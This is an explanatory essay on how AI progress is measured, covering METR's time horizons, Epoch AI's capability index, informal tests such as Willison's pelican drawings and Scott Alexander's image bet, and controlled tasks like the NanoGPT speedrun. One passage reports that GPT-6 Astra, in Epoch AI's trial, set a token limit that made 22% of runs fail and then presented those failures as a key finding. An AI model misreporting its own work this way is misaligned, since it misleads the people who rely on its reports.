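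Someone who tested GPT-5 on a single two-hour task would have had about a one in three chance of picking a task it always passed, and the same chance of picking one it always failed. In those cases, they would have concluded that GPT-5 was either reliable or useless at work of this length, however many times they ran the task.

The date when models master a single task is just as misleading. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and two people each have a task that takes two hours. One task is as hard for AI as a typical eight-hour task, so models will master it eight months later than its length suggests. The other is only as hard as a typical half-hour task, so models will master it eight months early. The two people will date the arrival of "two-hour tasks" 16 months apart, even though both ran and graded their tasks correctly.

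METR's suite averages out such differences only where it has enough tasks. *How to game the METR plot* complains that the first suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay during 2025. The count comes from METR's published data. If a model passes half of 14 tasks, and always gets the same result on each, the standard error of its success rate is 13 percentage points. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in well under 1% of them.

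### Whether the trend is more certain than its points

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to 12. Taken literally, this is a doubling time of two months. But if either estimate is off by a factor of two, which is an ordinary error for METR, the doubling time could be anything from about one month to nearly ten. Over six years and many doublings, the same error barely changes the estimated doubling time. Kwa gives the example of GPT-2, whose horizon might have been half a second or three seconds without much change to the slope.

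Some errors in the human times also leave the slope unchanged. If METR's contractors take twice as long over every task as they should, every horizon doubles, so log h rises by the same amount for every model and the line keeps its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the chart with uncertain human times instead of fixed ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 when the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people.

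Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the errors vary with task length. Very short tasks take almost everyone a similar time, but a specialist might finish a long one much faster than METR's contractors did. Suppose the shortest times are right and the longest are twice what they should be. Models that seem to go from one hour to eight in a year would really have gone from one to four, and the doubling time would be six months instead of four. Witkin is right that this could distort a recent trend. Over the whole chart, though, task lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so the same mistake would lengthen the doubling time by only about 8%.

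Kwa concedes a version of this objection, which a colleague, Tom Cunningham, had raised. METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longest tasks have no human timings. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This bias wouldn't be visible in the public data.

It is even harder to tell which kind of curve the horizons follow. METR defends its straight line on a logarithmic scale by arguing that exponential growth fit the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than the linear and hyperbolic curves it tried, and that growth shows no sign of slowing. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four candidate shapes on that scale, including METR's straight line and one that bends upward, fit the data equally well. With the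 straight line, the horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, but with the upward curve it could do so as early as July 2028.

Even a forecast of a few years can go wrong, because a well-measured past rate may not continue. The original trend implied a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030, and in January 2026 Kwa still thought the paper's forecast had done well. If the leading horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will pass 167 hours in mid-2027. Both inputs are rough, but they put the date about three years earlier than the original trend did.

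Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the time-horizon scale represent equal gains in ability. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results, then compared it with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely changed between two minutes and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

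Their new estimates predict unseen results better than METR's method does, mainly for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. But when they plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them to human time, the points nearly matched METR's original chart. METR's line may therefore track ability on this suite better than it tracks the length of task a model can handle. Its spacing has at least closely matched a scale derived in another way, unlike the marks that two graders might give to Mollick's otters.

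### What the horizon says about real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues listed the differences: a program scores the result, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake rarely ruins the work, and the environment doesn't change unless the model changes it. They also rated the tasks for messiness. Witkin notes that no model in the paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and thinks METR should have made this its main result.

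Kwa adds that using automatically scored tasks may favour AI. Companies train models by rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a program can check, so they could train on tasks similar to any that METR scores automatically, even if METR's own tasks are private. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge all of their work than when a program tests part of it.

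The open-ended tasks in the November update were meant to go beyond this limit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of two of them. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are evidence against interpreting a week-long horizon as the ability to do a researcher's week of work, though two kinds of task are a small sample of what judgment involves.

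Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some fields the measure may not work at all. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success. The price should roughly reflect the hours of work, and Kwa did not know why there was no relation.

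Witkin's other main complaint is about the people whose times set the scale. METR recruited them largely through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also paid bonuses for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors.

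METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. This comparison is fair in that the AI also starts without knowing the project, but an employer who reads "12 hours" as a day and a half of an experienced engineer's work will expect far too much. Witkin's claim that it is impossible to draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark seems too strong, because slow contractors make the horizons too long but can't explain why later models pass tasks that earlier ones failed.

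*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmark horizons and real work directly. It compares the horizons with data OpenAI published on AI use in its own research and with data on AI use in Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, Naam reconstructs a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes.

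For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam uses horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of METR's measurements. The index is a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. With β = 0.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven work weeks, far more than the single work week reported from METR's update. If a work week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the same slope gives an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is 20 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times.

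A 20-fold gap would still be large, but differences in how people define the tasks could account for much of it. If OpenAI's figure refers to the time its own staff would need, the 5- to 18-fold advantage of engineers who know their code might explain most of the gap. Impossible tasks could also matter, an objection Naam discusses too. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks in a company's records. A model would then have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, this would shrink the measured 80% horizon from 1.2 hours to about seven minutes, without any change in the model.

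These explanations help explain the mismatch, but someone handing over real work still faces vague requests, missing context and perhaps impossible tasks. Naam's figures suggest that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how much of that work will succeed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, benchmarks will also be a poor guide to the rate of progress on such work, though four months is a short period for estimating a rate.

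Sources disagree even on whether METR's 80% horizons are too long or too short. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's own alternative curves and its correction for noisy human times mostly make the 80% horizons longer. The 80% figure depends on the slope of the curve as well as its midpoint, and Kwa says METR had treated the figure as something of an afterthought.

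In the note, Kwa rejects several common readings of the horizon. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so the horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own. A horizon of X hours doesn't mean that people can delegate every task shorter than X, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work automated, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably need it with harder problems that take people longer to solve. To convert a horizon into a gain in research speed, Kwa says, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and finishing the work by hand, using data such as screen recordings.

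## How indices link many benchmarks, and whether informal rankings agree with them

METR can put short and long tasks on one scale because it has timed people doing them. Most benchmarks have no human times, and each covers only a narrow range of difficulty, which makes it hard to compare models released a few years apart. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor, GPT, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Few people still run old models by the time a test like FrontierMath appears, and there is little reason to run new models on a test like WinoGrande.

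Models of intermediate age have often been run on both old and new benchmarks, and their results can connect the two. Psychometricians call this linking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used it to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it now estimates from 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some DeepMind researchers worked on it, but Epoch AI controls the index.

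### One scale for models and benchmarks

The formula is the item response curve again, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item and a percentage score in place of a pass or fail:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excluded models with three or fewer scores. The formula doesn't use release dates or training costs, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better.

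The scores alone can't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because those two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin is the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

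In an invented example of how the linking works, model A is old, model C is new, and only model B has scores on both tests.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 90% | 10% |
| C | not taken | 50% |

Let both slopes be 1 and the old test's difficulty be 0. A scored 50% on the old test, so its capability is also 0. B scored 90%, so its capability is ln 9, or about 2.2. B scored only 10% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 2.2 higher than B's capability, or about 4.4. C scored 50% on the new test, so its capability is also about 4.4. A and C both scored 50% on the tests they took, but the formula predicts that C would score 98.8% on the old test.

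This comparison depends on B. If B's developer had trained it on questions like those in the new test and it had scored 20%, the new test would appear easier, and C's estimated capability would fall from 4.4 to 3.6 even though C's score hadn't changed. The link therefore requires that B not be unusually suited to either test, which is a form of measurement invariance. Four scores also can't determine the slopes. If the new test's slope were 2 instead of 1, C's estimated capability would be 3.3.

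A real index has many models in B's position, so each one's peculiarities matter less. It can also estimate the benchmarks' slopes, which differ a lot. Epoch AI rates WeirdML and ARC-AGI as equally difficult, at 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Scores close to 0% or 100% carry little information, so the index includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where hardly any model has done well yet.

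Weaknesses in the benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weights models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of private models do, so the index may understate how far open models trail private ones. Checking Mollick's inference from his otters that open models are often only months behind would require a measure without this bias.

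### What the index says about the speed of progress

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To give the units a more familiar meaning, they compared the capabilities with METR's time horizons and obtained

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

An increase of 0.55 in C multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which means that it doubles roughly every four months.

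They also looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best breakpoint was April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of two. However, in simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average.

Later evidence of acceleration is stronger but still depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted results not used to fit them. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was two separate lines, with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model five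 attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers and companies have focused their training most.

Any claim about acceleration also assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equivalence depends partly on the choice of formula. An analyst could stretch the top of the scale and adjust the curves to match, which would make recent progress look faster while predicting exactly the same scores. The roughly linear relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon somewhat supports the usual spacing.

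### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew heavily on the company's own version of the index. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

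Anthropic's index, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. Few results connect this data to Epoch AI's public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of method therefore adds about as much uncertainty as statistical noise does, and the lowest estimate implies hardly any acceleration.

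With models from all developers included, METR's estimate was 1.4. One possible explanation, Bot Mutiny reports, is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. Another is that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first would inflate the ratio by making Anthropic's past improvement look slower than it was. If the recent rate is 20 points a year, an earlier rate of 10.5 gives a ratio of 1.9, and an earlier rate of 14 gives 1.4.

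Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A person who reruns a favourite prompt on each public release could not have found this.

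Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR warned that its estimate might be too high if the models are overfitted to the benchmarks, and that many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but it based this judgment on other evidence, since the index measures only the models. Anthropic's staff had given estimates as high as 12x in informal Slack polls, but METR gave these little weight because people had put little thought into them.

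### Whether one number is enough

The index gives each model a single capability score, so two models with the same score should do equally well on every benchmark, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true, but it works fairly well as an approximation. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation between models on average.

The errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. Several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted there. A separate analysis that Ho and colleagues cite found a second dimension in the scores, which its author named "Claudiness". Models that rank high on it are strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

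In the autumn of 2026, this second dimension was large enough to change which model came first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering alone, Astra has 164 and Fable 167. An index with more software benchmarks could have put Fable ahead overall. Ho and colleagues point out that even splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight, because their method counts benchmarks, not questions.

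Epoch AI also tests models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave them tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, but their work on every task needed revision or would have been rejected. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

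Three weeks later, Hong (2026) reported results for their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI. If general capability were all that mattered, they should have scored about the same on this work. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

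The gap between Fable and Astra might reverse on another employer's tasks, since Epoch AI's work is mostly research and writing about AI, and the October round covered only five categories of task. Averages from different rounds are also hard to compare because Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. For example, it removed a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping the easiest tasks lowers a model's average even if the model hasn't changed, which is the linking problem on a small scale.

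### Ranking pelicans by paired comparison

Willison's Elo ranking of about 30 pelicans in June 2025 is the closest his series has come to a numerical scale. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, also gave a reason for each choice, according to AI Engineer's *What Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress*. In the Elo system, the chance that the judge prefers drawing i to drawing j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

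where R is a drawing's rating. As in the index, the chance depends only on a difference between two numbers. Two drawings that never meet can therefore still be compared if both have met a third, just as model B linked A and C.

Each drawing appeared in about 33 of the 500 comparisons on average, so each rating has a standard error of at least 60 Elo points. With a gap of 60 points, the judge would prefer the better drawing only 59% of the time, so neighbours in the ranking could easily swap places. More comparisons would settle the order of these drawings, but would not show whether the same models would draw as well again.

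Willison noticed that quality didn't follow price. For example, o1-pro's pelican cost 88 cents and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 4.5 cents. He couldn't have compared his ratings with the ECI, because its scale depends on GPT-5, which came out two months later. The "surprising correlation" he remembered between pelicans and general quality was an impression. He didn't calculate it, and most of his pelicans have no marks to calculate it from.

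That impression became harder to sustain in April 2026, when the small Qwen model on Willison's laptop beat Claude Opus 4.7. He concluded that the pelican test was no longer a good guide to usefulness, not that Qwen was the more useful model.

### Why agreement over several years is easy to get

A drawing test can agree closely with general capability across several years of models and still be almost useless for choosing between two new ones. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the leading models gain about 15 points a year, or about 30 over two years. By contrast, the top three models in Lee's comparison scored 166, 164 and 162.

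Suppose that the quality of a pelican, measured in ECI points, equals the model's general capability plus everything else that affects the drawing, such as luck, special training and the grader's taste. If general capability has a standard deviation of s across the models tested, and these other influences have a standard deviation of e, the correlation between pelicans and capability is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

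The table compares a fairly good drawing test (e = 5) with a poor one (e = 15). The value of s is 15 for models spanning several years and 2 for the leading models of a single month.

| | Good test (e = 5) | Poor test (e = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across several years | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Correlation within one month | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Chance of ranking two models correctly if they are 30 points apart | over 99.9% | 92% |
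| Chance of ranking two models correctly if they are 2 points apart | 61% | 54% |

Both tests would produce an impressive chart of progress from 2022 to 2026. But people most want an answer when comparing two models released in the same month, and there even the good test is only slightly better than chance at picking the stronger model.

The Qwen result is more likely if the test has become worse. If Qwen was 15 points less capable than Opus, the good test would put it ahead about 2% of the time and the poor test about 24% of the time. One surprise can't establish that the test has gone from good to poor, but Qwen's second win, with the flamingo, and GLM-5.2's pelicans in July also suggest that special training, or the lack of it, now affects the drawings more than it used to. The correlation over the whole series could still be around 0.7, so a chart of all Willison's pelicans could look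 convincing even if he is right that the link is mostly gone for new models.

Almost anything that rises over time will correlate with the index. For example, the number of posts under Willison's pelican tag on each leading model's release date would correlate with it because both have risen since 2024, but nobody would use that number to choose a model. The same caution applies to agreement between formal measures. When Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict METR's time horizons for models they had held back, the scores explained 85% of the variation. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, so a single benchmark could also do fairly well over such a wide range of models. Two well-known benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing the average.

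A fairer check is whether models that draw better than others of the same date also score higher on the index. An analyst could subtract the trend over time from both sets of scores and correlate what is left. If the true correlation were 0.37, as for the good test, the analyst would need about 55 models for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. No month has that many leading releases, so the analyst would have to pool models from several years, with every pelican graded by the same standard.

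## What makes a repeated fixed task more informative

Checking pelicans against an index takes dozens of models, but a controlled experiment can compare two models directly on a single task.

### Two models, one task and random assignment

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new examples. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

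This design avoids several problems of informal comparisons. Each participant used only one model, because someone who did the task first with Opus 4.6 and then with Fable 5 would already know which changes worked. Models were assigned at random, so better programmers were no more likely to get the newer one. The score was a running time, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Everyone could use AI, whereas having to give it up had driven people away from METR's earlier trial of programmers. In February, METR (2026) had planned to reduce that problem with shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay.

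The 1.8 is a ratio of times, and it can be large even when the newer model's results are only slightly better. Suppose a script initially takes 60 minutes to run, and the Opus group cuts this to 32 minutes after four hours of work, 31 after six and 30 after eight. If the Fable group reaches 30 minutes after 4.4 hours, it gets there 1.8 times as fast, but its script is then less than two minutes faster than the Opus group's. If the Opus group had improved its script steadily, the same ratio would reflect a much larger difference.

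The experiment also had only one task, so the result could reflect a general advantage of Fable 5 or a particular strength in speeding up scripts. It had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with working alone. Active working time leaves out time spent waiting for the AI or doing something else, so the saving in calendar time could be larger or smaller. METR published the pilot as a research note, its format for unpolished work that has had less review. Still, the pilot is much better evidence than a programmer's impression that the new model is twice as fast.

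### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR also reuses a fixed task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, when it tests Anthropic's models before release. The task is a constrained version of a public competition in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. In April, METR (2026) wrote that such competitions are especially useful when they resemble real AI research, and that they make it possible to compare AI agents' contributions with human progress over time.

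METR gives the speedrun a limited role. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran it alongside Sunlight, a task in open-ended research and report writing, and LMCA, a set of conceptual arguments. All three only complemented the main evidence, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including the speedrun and LMCA, to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. A speedrun is relevant to both questions but can't settle either, because the answers also depend on how the company's researchers spend their time.

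METR relied more on the speedrun when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged this model to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its strong speedrun and information from Anthropic. Verifiable tasks are those whose results a program can check. METR did not extend this judgment to all research. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

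An evaluation in June had already shown the need for different kinds of task. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered. More software tasks of the same kind might not have exposed that weakness.

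In July, METR (2026) reported on longer experiments with the full competition. It started from a record set in March, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let AI agents look for improvements in six runs that cost more than $10,000. METR tracked the best time so far, so every agent seemed to make progress. But when METR timed the final programs again, those from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were no faster than the starting program. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made real improvements, although smaller than their best times suggested.

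Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries enough useless changes will eventually get a lucky time. If the variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds and an agent tests 100 useless changes once each, the best time will on average be about 0.75 seconds faster than a typical one, an apparent gain of almost 1%. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimates that a real 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. Timing the winning program several more times exposes the false gain at very little cost.

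METR also recommends a continuous score, such as seconds, over pass or fail, because it takes fewer runs to reveal differences between models. Some of its other conditions are harder to meet. The agent should not have trained on the task, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models on NanoGPT. The agent also should not know about later records, so a recent record is a better starting point, but it may already include the improvements that AI agents find easily. A famous fixed task can therefore become easier or harder for new models, depending on which record they start from.

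### A bet with the terms agreed beforehand

An amateur can also fix the terms of a test in advance, as the blogger Scott Alexander did in a bet with a reader called Vitor. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the right objects but often combined them wrongly. Alexander bet $100 that within three years image generators would be able to combine objects correctly, a skill researchers call compositionality. He describes the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

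The bet had five prompts. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. Another asked for an astronaut holding a fox that was wearing lipstick. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images had "the scene correct in every particular". If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

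In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory after judging that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of five prompts. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced the people in his prompts with robots. He also graded the models differently. He rejected DALL-E 2's picture of a farmer in front of a cathedral instead of inside it because he was "being unkind", but he counted Imagen's robot as a farmer, partly because it wore a hat.

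Alexander's readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had ten of its workers judge the pictures. The cat in a top hat was the only one that a majority accepted. On the best llama picture, they split five to five over whether a globe near the animal's tail was a bell. None thought the robot looked like a farmer. Other workers guessed the prompts from the pictures, and none mentioned lipstick on the fox. In another test, 20 workers compared the two generators without knowing which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, a much smaller lead than Alexander's score of three to nil, and he agreed to wait.

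The community forecast in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%, but 2023 ended without a win. In January 2024, Surge AI collected ten images per prompt from each of two newer generators, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and had five workers rate them. DALL-E 3 succeeded on nine of its ten cat images and two of its ten farmer images but on none for the other three prompts, so it scored two out of five. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed.

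On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted a basketball of doubtful color as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The rule was more lenient than it looks. A model that gets each image right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten images (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and therefore a 77% chance of succeeding on at least three of five prompts. GPT-4o did much better than the rule required by getting the first image right for all five prompts. Even a model that was right half the time would do that only 3% of the time.

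The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet, but not the wider argument. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objects that companies could have trained on the prompts, which had been public for three years, and that success on five prompts doesn't show mastery of compositionality. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times. That prompt is much harder than the ones in the bet, so the failures aren't evidence that GPT-4o had been trained on the old prompts. Another of his prompts, in which a scientist at a nightclub holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it, is a fairer comparison. GPT-4o got it right, which counts slightly against the idea that it had only learned the five scenes in the bet.

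Marcus is right about the limits of the result, though. Alexander reported that GPT-4o failed on a longer prompt with the fox, the raven and a newspaper. The bet settled whether a model could do a particular task by a set date, but the two men still disagreed about what that implied for other pictures.

### A protocol for one person

Someone with a favourite prompt can borrow most of these precautions. Each step below corrects a particular fault in an ordinary series of reruns.

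1. Write down the criteria before looking at any results. This keeps the standard from changing to suit the pictures, as it did when Alexander counted a hat as a farmer. "Correct in every particular" was not precise enough to settle what counts as a bell or a red ball. For a pelican, a better criterion would be that both feet touch the pedals. Trying the criteria on a few old drawings first will reveal most of the ambiguities.

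2. Choose the number of runs in advance, give every model the same number, and report how many succeed. This limits the effect of luck and removes the temptation to try once more. When Alexander tested Google's PARTI in 2022, the picture that would have given it a third success was the eleventh, one more than the rule allowed, and he didn't count it.

3. Record the exact model, date, harness, tools and reasoning effort, so that a change in the product doesn't pass for a change in the model. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists these settings for many models on a version of the speedrun. Muse Spark 1.2 got almost the same result as Muse Spark 1.1 with far fewer tokens. But the two versions ran in different harnesses at different effort levels, so the saving may not come from the newer model. Without the settings, a reader would probably have credited the model with it.

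4. Add several sibling prompts that differ in detail but not in difficulty, as Castillo did with other animals and vehicles. They show whether a gain is peculiar to the famous prompt. Some should differ a lot from it, since a company may have trained on the whole class.

5. Keep some of the prompts unpublished, so that nobody can train on them deliberately. A tester can still let others check the results later by publishing a cryptographic hash of each secret prompt, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the prompt.

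6. Save every output, then regrade old and new ones together in random order with the names hidden. This corrects for a grader who has become stricter or expects more from a famous model. Alexander heard that someone had won the bet with Imagen in September 2024, but the person had not posted the pictures and couldn't remember all the details, so there was nothing to grade.

7. Rerun the old model whenever a new one comes out, with the same settings and on the same day. When METR reran the record-holding speedrun program on its own machines, it was slightly slower than the published time. Comparing the agents' programs with the published record would have made their improvements look too small. A rerun also gives the old model another chance at a task that the tester may have chosen because it was unlucky.

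8. Publish the failures and the unchanged results too. The developers of Ruby on Rails (2026), a set of tools for building web applications, run each task of their AI benchmark three times. They reported that Claude Fable had completed around 95% of tasks in preliminary runs but had "got unlucky" in the official one. They kept the official score. Replacing it with the better one would have been an easy way to turn noise into progress.

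9. Include tasks of several difficulties, from one that current models nearly always pass to one that they nearly always fail. This keeps part of the test informative when a single task would have reached its floor or ceiling.

The steps partly depend on each other. Saved drawings are of little use for measuring progress if the tester kept only the best of each batch, and rerunning an old model with a new harness isn't a fair comparison. A tester who can manage only a few steps should probably start with repeated runs, sibling prompts and complete records. Regrading can come later if the outputs still exist, but testers can't recover deleted drawings and often can't rerun withdrawn models.

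### A ladder of tasks and its doubling time

A series of tasks that get steadily harder looks like a small version of METR's time-horizon chart, so it is tempting to calculate a rate of progress from it. Suppose a tester decides that a task has fallen when a new model passes at least three runs out of five. A task that takes a person one hour falls, and a year later so does one that takes eight hours. That is three doublings in a year, so

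doubling time = 12 months / log₂(8/1) = 12/3 = 4 months

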